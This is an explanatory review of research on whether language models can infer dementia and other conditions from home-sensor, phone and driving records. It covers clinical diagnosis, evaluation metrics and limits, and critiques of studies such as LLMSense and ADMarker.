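# Can language models infer illness from behaviour and sensor data? Accuracy, calibration and validation

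## What it takes to infer illness from behaviour

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have begun to give them records of a person's daily life, from home sensors, phones, wristbands or recorded speech, and ask whether that person may have dementia, depression or another condition.

In a typical case, a 78-year-old woman lives with her family, and for four weeks a box about 20 centimetres across stands in her living room. It holds a microphone, a radar and a depth camera, which measures distances and does not capture faces. Software turns the signals into a list of timed activities, such as sitting from 9.10, watching television from 9.40 and a phone call at 11.05. At the end, someone gives the list to a language model and asks whether she is cognitively impaired.

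The woman is invented, but Ouyang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *ADMarker*, put the same box in the homes of 91 people aged 61 to 93 and looked for 22 activities that the medical literature links to Alzheimer's disease. Ouyang and Srivastava (2024), in *LLMSense*, asked language models to infer illness from four-week activity records of elderly people.

A behaviour trace is a time-ordered record of what a person did. Traces vary widely in kind and length. Of the earlier dementia studies that Ouyang and colleagues list, one each used a week of wrist movement, ten minutes of speech recorded in a laboratory, a year of GPS data from the person's car, and two years of signals from motion sensors at home. Phones and wearables also record sleep, steps, location and screen use. Most of this is passive sensing, which requires no action from the person while it runs. Inferring illness from such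 data means drawing a meaningful conclusion about the person's life. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) see real progress in recognising momentary behaviour, such as walking, but a large remaining gap between that and conclusions of this kind.

### The conditions

Dementia is a syndrome, a pattern of symptoms that several diseases can produce. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Langenhove, Van Mossevelde and colleagues, 2026), a consensus statement by 31 Belgian experts, defines it as an acquired and measurable decline in one or more areas of thinking that interferes with everyday independence. In mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the decline is also measurable and greater than age would explain, but the person remains independent.

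According to WHO's *Dementia* (2026), 57 million people had dementia in 2021, and nearly 10 million more develop it each year. Alzheimer's disease contributes to 60–70% of cases. Other cases come from damaged blood vessels, abnormal protein deposits inside nerve cells (Lewy bodies) or degeneration of the frontal lobe, and many people have more than one form.

Experts disagree about how to define Alzheimer's disease, which involves plaques of a protein called amyloid and tangles of another called tau in the brain. In 2024 a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association defined the disease by amyloid pathology alone, with or without symptoms. The International Working Group, a separate panel of researchers, also requires matching symptoms. Anyone who tests a sensor system has to choose a definition, because an 80-year-old with amyloid and a good memory has the disease under the first but is only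 "at risk" under the second. About a third of cognitively normal people have amyloid by age 80, and many of them never develop dementia. Van Langenhove and colleagues cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, against 12.9% for a man without it.

Researchers also look for depression and anxiety in behavioural data. Depression is low mood or loss of interest that lasts for weeks, usually with changes in sleep, appetite, energy or concentration. Anxiety disorders involve excessive, hard-to-control fear or worry. Clinicians rely on interviews and questionnaires because no scan or blood test can confirm either diagnosis.

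### How clinicians diagnose dementia

NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, advises doctors to start by taking a history from the person and, if possible, from someone who knows them well, whom clinicians call an informant. People with cognitive decline often lack insight into it, and all fifteen guidelines that Cronin, Jennings and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *The role of general practitioners in dementia diagnosis* recommend involving an informant. A close informant's concern generally predicts impairment better than the patient's own complaints, according to *How to choose the most appropriate cognitive test to evaluate cognitive complaints*, an article for family doctors.

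If dementia still seems possible, the doctor examines the person, orders blood and urine tests, and gives a brief cognitive test such as the Mini-Cog. NICE tells doctors not to rule out dementia because of a normal score alone. Much of this work is done to exclude other causes. Delirium (sudden confusion, often from an infection), depression, poor sight or hearing, and certain medicines can all impair thinking, and NICE tells doctors to investigate them before referring anyone to a memory clinic. Blood tests may reveal a thyroid disorder or a vitamin deficiency.

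Specialists at the clinic can test memory, attention, language and reasoning at length. They order an MRI scan to look for strokes, tumours and bleeding. If they suspect Alzheimer's disease, they may measure amyloid and tau in spinal fluid or look for amyloid with a PET scan. These measurable signs of disease are called biomarkers, and new blood tests for them are quickly becoming available. Psychiatric News, in *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026), reported that the US regulator cleared two in one week in August 2026, doubling the number available. Van Langenhove and colleagues would keep these blood tests in specialist memory clinics for now and offer biomarker tests only to people with objective cognitive decline.

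The Alzheimer's Association's *New Clinical Practice Guideline on the Process for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) recommends that the result have three parts: how impaired the person is, which symptoms they have, and which disease or condition probably causes them. The question about the 78-year-old woman covers only the degree of impairment, so after a correct "yes" her doctor would still have to identify her symptoms and their probable cause.

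Each participant in *ADMarker* took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of thinking. A neuropsychologist then interviewed those whose scores were low or did not fit their medical records, and combined the interviews with MRI scans to reach the final diagnoses, without using the sensor data. Researchers call such a diagnosis the reference standard. It is the best available answer to who has the condition, and they judge new tests against it.

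### Why a change in behaviour is only indirect evidence

Dementia is defined partly by a loss of independence in daily activities. Ouyang and colleagues chose their 22 activities with this in mind and noted the stage of Alzheimer's disease at which each declines. Cleaning, writing and using the phone decline at the mild stage, dressing and eating at the moderate or severe stage, and standing only at the severe stage. A log in which the harder activities decline while the basic ones continue is therefore some evidence of early disease.

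The log is weak evidence of dementia or MCI. Both diagnoses require a measured decline in thinking, which the log does not record. People with MCI, whom early detection is meant to reach, are independent by definition, so their days may look much like anyone else's. The log may also miss the activities that matter. Van Langenhove and colleagues give managing money as an example of a skill that fails in mild Alzheimer's dementia, but it is not among the 22 activities, and a depth camera could hardly detect it.

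Suppose the woman made ten phone calls in the first week and two in the last. WHO lists withdrawal from social activities among the common changes in dementia, and says that changes in mood and behaviour sometimes come before memory problems. But she may be depressed, going deaf, or have a sister staying with her. She may also have started phoning from the bedroom. The *ADMarker* box covered only the living room, collected data only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and lost a sensor about two to six times a day. For one participant with Alzheimer's disease, 82% of the daily-activity samples were labelled "out of home", so few samples could show what the participant did at home.

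Dementia usually comes on slowly. *How to choose the most appropriate cognitive test to evaluate cognitive complaints* explains that symptoms that develop within days or weeks point to delirium or another neurological condition. A slow decline would barely show in a four-week log, so a steep fall counts, if anything, against dementia and is a reason to see a doctor soon.

A month of data can provide a snapshot to compare with other people's, but people differ for reasons unrelated to illness. The cognitively normal participants in *ADMarker* averaged 70.7 years old and those with MCI 78.1, so age alone could account for part of any difference in how they spent their days. Van Langenhove and colleagues also note that the same cognitive profile can produce different levels of disability, depending on a person's earlier abilities, other illnesses, support at home and the complexity of their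 life. If a woman's family cooks and pays the bills, for example, her cognition can decline considerably before her log changes.

### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

Screening sorts people without a diagnosis into those who need a full assessment and those who don't. Diagnosis establishes what a particular person has. Monitoring follows someone over time, often after diagnosis, and compares them with their own past. That comparison removes many of the differences between households, so a behaviour trace could be useful for monitoring and still be a poor screening test.

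Health authorities are wary of dementia screening even with established tests. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), found insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening older adults; an update is in progress. It still encourages clinicians to stay alert for signs of impairment and to talk with patients and families about their concerns. NICE restricts case finding, the active search for undiagnosed dementia, to clinical trials that also offer an intervention to the people they diagnose. Case finding would include putting sensors in the homes of older people who have no complaint and using a model to analyse the logs.

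The purpose also determines which mistakes are tolerable. For amyloid blood tests, Van Langenhove and colleagues recommend a low threshold for screening or triage, so that few cases are missed, and a higher one for confirming a diagnosis, so that few healthy people are misdiagnosed.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model reads the logs of 100 invented people. Full clinical assessments have already established that 20 of them are impaired.

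| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Cleared by the model | 5 | 64 | 69 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom the model flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom it clears: 64 of 80, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact impaired: 15 of 31, or 48%.
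- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 79 of 100.

An accuracy of 79% is slightly worse than the 80% a program would score by ignoring the logs and answering "not impaired" every time. That 80% is called the majority-class baseline, and an accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with it.

Two other measures give low scores to the program that always answers no. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model scores 77.5%, and any program that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. The model's F1 is 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 16 + 5), or 0.59, and the program that always answers no scores zero. F1 does not count the 64 people whom the model correctly cleared. Some papers average F1 over both groups, which gives a different number, so readers need to check which version a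 paper reports.

Sample size matters here as well. With 20 impaired people, each one is worth five percentage points of sensitivity.

Positive predictive value matters most to someone who has just been flagged, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer in the group tested. The best-supported blood test for Alzheimer's, which measures a form of tau called pTau217, has sensitivity and specificity near 90%, but Van Langenhove and colleagues still say it is too early to use the test for general screening.

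Unlike the measures so far, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the cutoff for flagging someone. When the model gives each person a score, every impaired person can be compared with every unimpaired one, which makes 1,600 pairs in the example. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the impaired person has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

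Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out positive. If the model in the example had given each of the 31 flagged people a 90% chance of impairment, it would have been badly overconfident, since only 48% were impaired. The AUC would not reveal this because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged.

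### What a language model brings to the log

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The user's input is called the prompt. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains the task and the record but no solved examples, and the model has had no training on that task. A supervised model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, such as a large set of logs from people with known diagnoses.

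Such sets are scarce, which explains much of the interest in zero-shot use. Ouyang and Srivastava argue that conventional models, trained on few people, generalise poorly to new homes and populations, and that a language model's existing knowledge could make up for the missing examples. Their method is zero-shot only in a loose sense, because they refined their prompts on several samples until the answers were good enough, then applied them to unseen ones. Those samples influenced the prompts, although the model was not trained on them.

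"Knowledge" can mean three things here. The first is general world knowledge, which the model has absorbed from broad text. It includes ordinary routines, such as when people eat and sleep, and *TRACE* (2026) uses such knowledge to tell apart activities that produce similar signals in a home. It also includes medical knowledge from textbooks and patient leaflets. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless groups language models with lay people when studying who might notice dementia, and keeps expert judgement as a separate category. Lay people matter in its account because the person affected, or someone close to them, is often the first to sense a change and seek medical help.

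Supplied knowledge is medical literature or guidance that someone gives the model along with the task. The prompts in *LLMSense* have a "context" section for background such as how the researchers collected the data. This section could also hold a list of early signs of dementia or a page of NICE guidance. One advantage of supplying knowledge this way is that a reader can check exactly which material the model received, which is impossible for what it learned in training.

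Clinical expertise is skill in choosing what to ask and test and in weighing a patient's circumstances. Clinicians gain it by assessing patients and learning from how earlier cases turned out. Guidance in the prompt does not give a model this skill, because much of that guidance describes actions that a model with only a log can recommend but not carry out. General knowledge is enough to connect the woman's missing phone calls with social withdrawal. A page of guidance would add depression and hearing loss to the possible explanations. A clinician would ask her family when the calls began to drop off, and then check her hearing.

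## Turning a sensor record into text the model can read

Before a model can link the drop in the woman's phone calls to an illness, it has to detect the drop. Home sensors produce only entries such as "kitchen, motion, 07:16", and someone has to decide how to present thousands of these to the model as text. Researchers usually test this step by asking the model to name everyday activities, because they can check its answers against a record of what the person was doing.

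### Five ways to present one day

Suppose the woman's home has a simple motion sensor in each room and one in the hall. The model could receive a day of sensor data in five forms. The example day is invented and has far fewer events than real sensors would produce.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Raw readings | 03:10 bathroom, 03:16 bedroom, 07:02 bedroom, 07:05 bathroom, 07:16 kitchen, 07:41 living room, 12:30 kitchen, 12:58 living room, 15:10 hall, 16:25 hall, 16:28 living room, 18:05 kitchen, 18:40 living room, 22:10 bathroom, 22:20 bedroom |
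| Daily figures, later averaged over weeks | 15 events: living room 4, kitchen 3, bathroom 3, bedroom 3, hall 2 |
| Activities | 03:10 toilet, 07:16 preparing breakfast, 12:30 preparing lunch, 15:10–16:25 out, 18:05 preparing dinner, 22:20 sleeping |
| Written summary | She got up once in the night, made three meals, went out for just over an hour and went to bed at about 10.20 p.m. |
| Code | The events stay in a table. The model writes a program that counts bathroom events before 6 a.m. and gets back the number 1. |

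Raw readings keep the time and order of every event, but they fill the prompt quickly and leave all the interpretation to the model. Daily averages are short and make months easy to compare, but they lose the pattern within each day and the differences between days. For example, one bathroom trip every night for a week gives the same average as seven trips in one night and none on the other six.

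A list of activities, the form used in *LLMSense*, is closer to what a doctor would ask about, but each label is an inference. The sensors detected movement in the kitchen at 12:30, which may or may not have been lunch. They detected movement in the hall at 15:10 and 16:25 and nothing in between, so the woman may have gone out or may have sat still somewhere. Once the label "out" replaces those events, a model given only the list can't recover the other possibility. The written summary is the easiest to read but loses the most detail, including the time of the trip during the night.

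If the model can write code to analyse the sensor data, the full record stays available and a program does the arithmetic. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) describes PHIA, an agent (a language model that works in several steps and can use tools) that answers questions about data from wearables. PHIA writes code to analyse the data and can search the web for background. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) rebuilt PHIA to compare it with a newer system. The prompt for the rebuilt PHIA includes a table summarising the user's activity and sleep, which the model can query with Python code.

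The drawback is that the model receives only the results it requests. If it requests an average, the result may not show that a week of data is missing. If the table holds only daily totals, no program can recover what happened within a day.

Human annotators found PHIA's answers clear, relevant and unlikely to cause harm. The annotators knew Google's wearables and data analysis well, but no health experts checked the advice, and most of the questions needed no advanced health knowledge. The results therefore support using such an agent to look things up in a record, but do not show whether it can draw medical conclusions from one.

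### Recognising activities without training

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024) describes ADL-LLM, a system that turns sensor events into sentences. It pairs the events into states, such as "fridge door open from 12:32 to 12:33". It then cuts the day into overlapping windows of 16 or 60 seconds and uses fixed rules to describe each one from the person's point of view, for example that she is in the kitchen, opens the fridge and closes it after some seconds. The prompt also lists the rooms, the objects with sensors and the permitted activities. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, picks one activity for each window.

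The researchers used two public datasets, UCI ADL and MARBLE. UCI ADL covers two people in their own homes, for 14 days in Home A and 21 in Home B. MARBLE recorded 12 volunteers acting out scripted activities, and the researchers used only the recordings of people alone. Both homes and the MARBLE site had sensors on furniture, doors or appliances, so the system could detect more than movement. For comparison, the researchers trained three conventional models on 30% of each dataset and tested every system on the other 70%. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each activity, weighted by how common the activity is.

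| Dataset | ADL-LLM, no training | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| UCI ADL, Home A | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| UCI ADL, Home B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MARBLE | 0.80 | 0.82 |

This is a strong result for a model with no training on the task, especially since the conventional models were trained on the same residents they were tested on. More training data can widen the gap. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar zero-shot system with a model trained on 70% of the data. On MARBLE, the trained model scored 0.86 and the zero-shot system 0.80, but the two were about level on UCI ADL.

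The averages also obscure the results for the activities that matter most for dementia. Sleeping fills much of the UCI ADL record and is easy to recognise. ADL-LLM scored 1.00 for it in Home A and 0.94 in Home B, but in Home B it scored only 0.40 for preparing lunch and 0.33 for preparing dinner. The trained models did no better overall on these two. On MARBLE, ADL-LLM scored 0.13 for setting the table, against 0.58 for the best trained model, and 0.47 for taking medicines. It recognised medicine-taking only when the window included the medicine cabinet, and an open cabinet doesn't prove that anyone took a pill. It did better than the trained models on some rare activities. For leaving home on MARBLE, it scored 0.71 and they scored zero because they had been trained on too few examples.

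An earlier prompt, with simple descriptions of sensor events and few instructions, scored 0.55, 0.35 and 0.47 on the three tests. Small changes to the fuller prompt made little difference. Civitarese and colleagues had left out exact clock times because language models often handle numbers badly, but adding them left all three scores unchanged. Removing the instruction to reason step by step also had almost no effect.

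Fiori and colleagues replaced the sentences with JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and listed each state with its start and end times. With GPT-4o, they matched or slightly beat the published ADL-LLM scores, but those came from the older GPT-3.5, so the better model may have made up for a worse format. When Civitarese and colleagues gave their sentences to GPT-4o, the MARBLE score rose to 0.84, against 0.80 for JSON. The JSON prompt also asked for an explanation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format either.

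### Homes with little except motion sensors

Many homes have more limited sensors. CASAS, a widely used collection of smart-home datasets, relies mostly on motion sensors, so the main tests of ADL-LLM and the JSON system left it out. In an example from Fiori and colleagues, the resident of a CASAS home set off sensors near a desk, an armchair, the fridge, the stove and several other places within six minutes. GPT-4o gave most weight to the fridge and stove and answered "kitchen activity", but the correct label was "work". A trained model can learn that this pattern means work in this home, whereas general knowledge of kitchens suggests a kitchen activity.

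In 2024, privacy researchers tested whether someone without technical skills could use a chatbot to spy on a household. They uploaded one day of readings from a CASAS apartment to GPT-4 and asked for a timeline. It labelled 14 of the 24 hours correctly, and six of those were sleep. It did badly from noon onward, reporting lunch and dinner when no one had moved in the kitchen and missing a period when the resident was out. When the researchers asked for a routine covering a whole week, only 11 of 70 entries were right. In a second apartment, GPT-4 found a door left open for over an hour and a light left on for more than ten hours, but in the first, none of the unusual events it reported had happened. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on the daily timeline, even when given labelled examples.

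Both models still produced a believable timeline of the day when given the prompts with no data. A plausible timeline is therefore poor evidence that the model has used the record, and tests of such systems should include a run without data.

Dhekane and Ploetz (2025), in *Thou Shalt Not Prompt*, object to sending these records to a chatbot at all, because the household's private data goes to an outside company, monitoring stops if the service fails, and results can change when the company updates the model. They cite an experiment in which the same prompt worked less well on newer versions.

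Their alternative uses a small, publicly available language model that generates no text. A template first describes each stretch of sensor data: its start, end and duration, the two main locations and the two most active sensors. The researchers also write one sentence about each possible activity. The model converts each description and activity sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then chooses the activity whose embedding is closest to that of the sensor description.

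Accuracy was 81% on MARBLE, 71% and 63% in the CASAS homes Aruba and Milan, 69% on the ARAS dataset, and 50% and 46% in two harder CASAS homes. Dhekane and Ploetz describe these results as comparable to those of ADL-LLM and another prompted system. Their method depends heavily on the handwritten sentences. Replacing them with bare activity names cut accuracy in Aruba from 71% to 2%. Someone still has to supply knowledge of the home, even when the system needs no training.

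*TRACE* combines the two approaches. A trained recogniser makes a first guess, and a language model revises it using the time of day, recent activities and a description of the resident's routine. In the Aruba home, it labelled 85.9% of the time correctly, compared with 88.6% for the best conventional model. In the Milan home, where long activities such as sleep set off few sensors, it reached 54.0%, while no conventional model exceeded 16.1%. It also transferred better to a new home, scoring 55.8% when trained in Milan and tested in Aruba, while no conventional model exceeded 31%.

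That gain has a drawback for anyone looking for illness, because the prompt in *TRACE* discourages answers that don't fit the resident's routine unless the evidence for them is strong. If the woman starts wandering at 3 a.m., the system may first treat this as an error to correct, even though a health monitor needs to keep such departures from routine.

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. But a better model still cannot determine what someone did at a desk if the only sensor records just that she was near it.

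### From observations to conclusions

In *TRACE-TS*, a separate project despite the similar name, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for where the reasoning fails. They trained a small language model to reason in layers about movement data from wearables. The model lists observations about the signal, draws inferences from them, combines these into one conclusion and names the activity. Other language models then judged how well each layer agreed with a reference version, which a larger model had written with the help of a trained classifier.

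| Layer | Agreement when the activity was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 30.8% | 26.3% | 4.6 |
| Inferences | 64.2% | 41.7% | 22.5 |
| Overall conclusion | 88.7% | 14.8% | 73.9 |

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that failures arise mainly when the model combines observations into higher-level conclusions. The "kitchen activity" error fits this pattern, since GPT-4o listed the movements but gave the most weight to the wrong ones. But the gap for conclusions is large partly because of how agreement is measured, as a conclusion that leads to the wrong activity will rarely match a reference written for the right one. Agreement on observations was also low throughout, so the small gap for observations doesn't mean the model read the signal well.

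In the same paper, four general models prompted directly, without training, averaged between 19% and 28% accuracy on seven wearable datasets, while the best conventional model averaged 81%. Much of the success in smart homes depends on sensors whose output already has a meaning in words, such as "fridge door open", whereas acceleration along three axes has no such obvious description.

### Faults in the record

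Researchers mostly test on cleaned public datasets. Civitarese and colleagues expect a language model's general knowledge to help when sensors fail, but they did not test this. In a real home, several faults can look like a change in the person.

Missing data is the most common worry. Suppose a phone records 6,000 steps a day for 20 days and nothing for the next eight because its owner left it in a drawer. If the software stores the missing days as zeros, it will correctly calculate a four-week average of 4,286, an apparent fall of 29%. Rules for silent sensors can also hide gaps. When no motion sensor fires, *TRACE* keeps the person in the last known location, but if the last event came from the entrance and nothing follows for three minutes, it records the person as out. A dead battery in the living-room sensor could therefore make *TRACE* record an afternoon at home as an outing. The record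 needs a separate mark for "no data" and the number of valid days behind each average.

Other people create a different problem, since a motion sensor can't identify who moved. A carer who cooks at noon can make the woman appear to be preparing her own lunch, which would hide a decline. Visitors may appear as sudden bursts of activity or as movement in two distant rooms within seconds. A second resident produces such overlaps every day. ADL-LLM assumes that the person lives alone or that the system can identify who triggered each sensor. The method of Dhekane and Ploetz confused one resident's sleeping and waking with the other's in Cairo, a two-person CASAS home.

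Changing a device usually causes a jump in the record on a single date. A replacement smartwatch, for example, may measure sleep differently, which shifts the figures for every later night. Moving a home sensor causes similar errors, because the software relies on a list of sensor locations. If someone moves the kitchen sensor to the hall without updating the list, the model will receive fluent sentences about cooking that never took place. A log of installations, repairs and software updates lets a reader check whether a change in behaviour began on the same day as one of these events.

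Arithmetic errors produce totals that don't match the record. Sleep from 23:30 to 06:15 lasts 6 hours 45 minutes, but subtracting the times without accounting for midnight can give 17 hours 15 minutes. Calculating these totals in code and passing the results to the model removes most of these errors, provided someone checks the code.

Finally, a record may be too long for the prompt. The model may then ignore part of the data or some of the instructions, and the user may get no warning. The privacy researchers suspected that this had happened to GPT-4o in their CASAS tests. Asking the model for the first and last dates and the number of events on each day can reveal missing data. Splitting the record avoids the limit but multiplies the cost. Fiori and colleagues estimated that sending GPT-4o a 16-second window every few seconds would cost about $230 a day for one home. Splitting also means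 that no single prompt covers the weeks over which a decline would show.

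## Dementia from records of daily activity

Most activity recognisers work on windows of seconds or minutes, whereas LLMSense uses four weeks of data for a single judgement. Ouyang and Srivastava took logs from 16 elderly people, of whom six had Alzheimer's disease, six had mild cognitive impairment and four had neither. They asked three language models whether each person was cognitively impaired. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate, at 76%.

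The paper's abstract reports accuracy of over 80% on two tasks. In the second, which is unrelated to health, the models used light, noise and air readings to infer whether anyone was in an office. The only figure above 80% in the discussion of the results is 87.5%, for the office task.

### From four weeks to one answer

An LLMSense prompt has four parts. For the 78-year-old woman, it might look like this (the wording is invented):

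| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Objective | Decide whether this person is cognitively impaired. |
| Context | A box in her living room recorded her activities for four weeks. She is 78 and lives with her family. |
| Data | Day 1: 09:10 sitting, 09:40 watching television, 11:05 phone call, and so on for 28 days |
| Format | Answer "impaired" or "not impaired". |

Such a log can run to more than 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and models that received it all at once often gave ambiguous answers. Ouyang and Srivastava therefore used two queries, one to summarise the patterns in the log and another to draw a conclusion from the summary. When they tested this on Llama 2 13B, the smallest of the three models, its answers were more accurate, more consistent and less often undecided with the summary.

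A written summary can lose details that matter for diagnosing dementia. If the summary mentions only "regular phone calls", the model doesn't receive the information that calls fell from ten a week to two.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Ouyang and Srivastava ran every prompt five times. They counted a result as consistent if at least four of the five answers agreed. The two Llama models were more consistent than GPT-3.5 but less accurate. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a program that always answered "impaired" would be perfectly consistent.

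### What 76% means with 16 people

That program would also be hard to beat on accuracy. Twelve of the 16 people were impaired, so answering "impaired" every time would be correct in 75% of cases if each person supplied the same number. The paper does not report this baseline.

The model got 12 of 16 answers right, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 90%. This is the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, so the model could be hardly better than a coin toss or very good.

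The 76% figure can't come from one answer for each of 16 people, which could give 75% or 81% but nothing in between. It could come from five runs per person, since 61 right answers out of 80 rounds to 76%. In that case, GPT-3.5 gave one more right answer than the program that always outputs "impaired". Ouyang and Srivastava don't explain how they counted, and they may have split each log into several cases. Either way, repeated answers about the same person don't make up for the small number of people. The paper also doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so a reader can't tell how many of the four unimpaired people GPT-3.5 correctly identified as unimpaired.

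Three features of the set-up could have made the task easier than it would be in practice:

- People had labelled the activities by hand, so the models never had to cope with a recogniser's mistakes.
- Ouyang and Srivastava don't say whether the samples on which they refined the prompts came from the same people as the test samples. A new stretch of the same woman's log would be a much weaker test than a new woman.
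- The context part of a prompt can include demographic details. If the dementia prompt gave ages, the model may have answered partly from those. The example prompts in the paper are for the office task, so readers can't check.

The end of the paper is more cautious than the abstract. Ouyang and Srivastava acknowledge that the models' answers can still be unreliable, especially on complex tasks, and propose checking them against rules or human feedback. They also note that labelling every second of sensor data is very difficult, which is a problem for any method that starts from hand-made labels. They present the work as a source of insights and guidelines for using language models on sensor records, and that is a reasonable way to judge it. It shows that a general model can give a definite answer from a month of activities without diagnosed examples, but not that the answer is better than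 a guess based on the size of the groups.

### ADMarker: learning from diagnosed people

Systems trained on data from people with known diagnoses give a better idea of how much records of behaviour can reveal. In *ADMarker*, by Ouyang and colleagues, one model recognises activities in the sensor data, and a neural network then predicts the diagnosis from the frequency and duration of each activity.

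The first step, recognising activities, relied heavily on labelled data from each home. A recogniser trained in advance identified only 56% of new participants' activities correctly. Further training on their own data raised this to 90% with labels from tick-box diaries kept by participants and carers, and to 94% with labels from a labelling company. The researchers trained on the first week and tested on the last, so the higher scores apply to homes already included in the training data. The diaries were also less reliable for brief or irregular activities such as cleaning, which declines early in Alzheimer's disease.

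For the diagnosis, Ouyang and colleagues used data from 69 of the 91 people they recruited. The other 22 had less than a week of valid sensor data or very few labelled recordings with a person in them. Excluding them is defensible in an experiment, but a clinic using the system would have no result for about a quarter of its patients. The researchers split the 69 into three groups and tested each group on a network trained on the other two. The baselines below are calculated from the group sizes.

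| Task | People | Reported accuracy | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI or unimpaired | 25 and 22 | 88.9% | 53% |
| Alzheimer's disease or not | 22 and 47 | 71.4% | 68% |
| Unimpaired, MCI or Alzheimer's disease | 22, 25 and 22 | 64.3% | 36% |

The abstract's headline figure of 88.9% for "early AD diagnosis" excludes everyone who had Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy was only about three percentage points above the baseline when the task was to distinguish those people from the rest.

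It is surprising that the milder condition was so much easier to detect. Ouyang and colleagues themselves say it is extremely hard to tell people with MCI from unimpaired people by their activities. Only one of the 22 activities, sitting, was significantly associated with the difference (p < 0.05), and chance alone would produce about one such result.

The percentages also seem to come from very few people. Eight right out of nine is 88.9%, ten out of 14 is 71.4%, and nine out of 14 is 64.3%. No whole number of right answers among the 47 or 69 people in the table gives these figures. If 88.9% is eight out of nine, its 95% interval is about 57% to 98%.

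The network may have picked up differences in age or schooling between the groups rather than signs of impairment. The unimpaired participants had spent 10.6 years in education on average, compared with 5.8 for those with MCI. Accuracy was similar for people in their sixties, seventies and eighties, which is slight evidence that the network did not rely on age. But most of the youngest group may have been healthy, in which case a network could do well there by classifying nearly everyone as unimpaired. A direct check would be to predict the diagnosis from age and education alone and compare the accuracy.

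### Phones

In *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing*, Shen, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed up to six months of iPhone data from 36 people aged 65 or over. A neuropsychologist who reviewed the participants' test results judged 12 of them to be impaired. The researchers' app ran in the background and produced 147 daily measures of walking, travel, typing, calls, messages and phone use. They tested a model on each person in turn after training it on the other 35.

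| Information used | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.656 |
| Phone data | XGBoost, a conventional model, on 30-day summaries | 0.505 |
| Phone data | Neural network, on the sequence of days | 0.660 |
| Phone data, with more weight on demographically similar people in training | Neural network | 0.756 |
| Phone data plus age, sex and education, with the same weighting | Neural network | 0.780 |

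Six months of phone data did no better by AUC than three easily recorded facts about each person. The phone data did better (0.604 against 0.473) on a measure that gives more weight to finding the impaired minority. The two highest scores depended on artificial training sequences, which the researchers made by swapping similar days in a person's record.

XGBoost received averages of a month of behaviour and performed poorly, while the network received the days in order. This suggests that averaging can remove much of the useful information, so a language model given a table of averages may also perform poorly.

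Shen and colleagues report that most of the improvements are highly significant. Their tests compare repeated training runs on the same 36 people, so they show that the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky run but can't establish whether it would hold for other people.

In this study, the impaired group had about two years more schooling than the unimpaired group, and the best model treated more education as a sign of impairment. In *ADMarker*, the impaired groups had less schooling than the unimpaired group, so a model that learned how education relates to impairment from one study would apply the wrong pattern to the other.

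Shen and colleagues also excluded people whose phones recorded too irregularly. They point out that using a phone takes mental effort, so gaps in people's data may reflect their cognition.

### Cars

The strongest result of this kind comes from driving data. *Early Detours* (Chen, Carr and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Washington University in St. Louis that put GPS loggers in the cars of people aged 65 and over who agreed to yearly clinical and cognitive assessments. The team's article in *Neurology* covers up to 40 months of driving by 298 people, 56 of them with MCI.

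Practical Neurology's *Driving Patterns May Reveal Early Cognitive Decline* correctly reports that driving data identified mild cognitive impairment with an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.89), which is much better than guessing. Neuroscience News' *The Way You Drive Might Signal Mild Cognitive Impairment* misreports this figure as "82% accuracy". That accuracy would be a poor result, because 81% of the drivers were unimpaired and a program that classified every driver as unimpaired would do nearly as well.

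Driving data also seem to add to what a doctor could learn more easily. Demographic details, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease and cognitive test scores together gave 76%, again presumably an AUC. Adding the driving data raised it to 0.87. The most useful measures included trip distance, speeding and how varied the person's destinations were.

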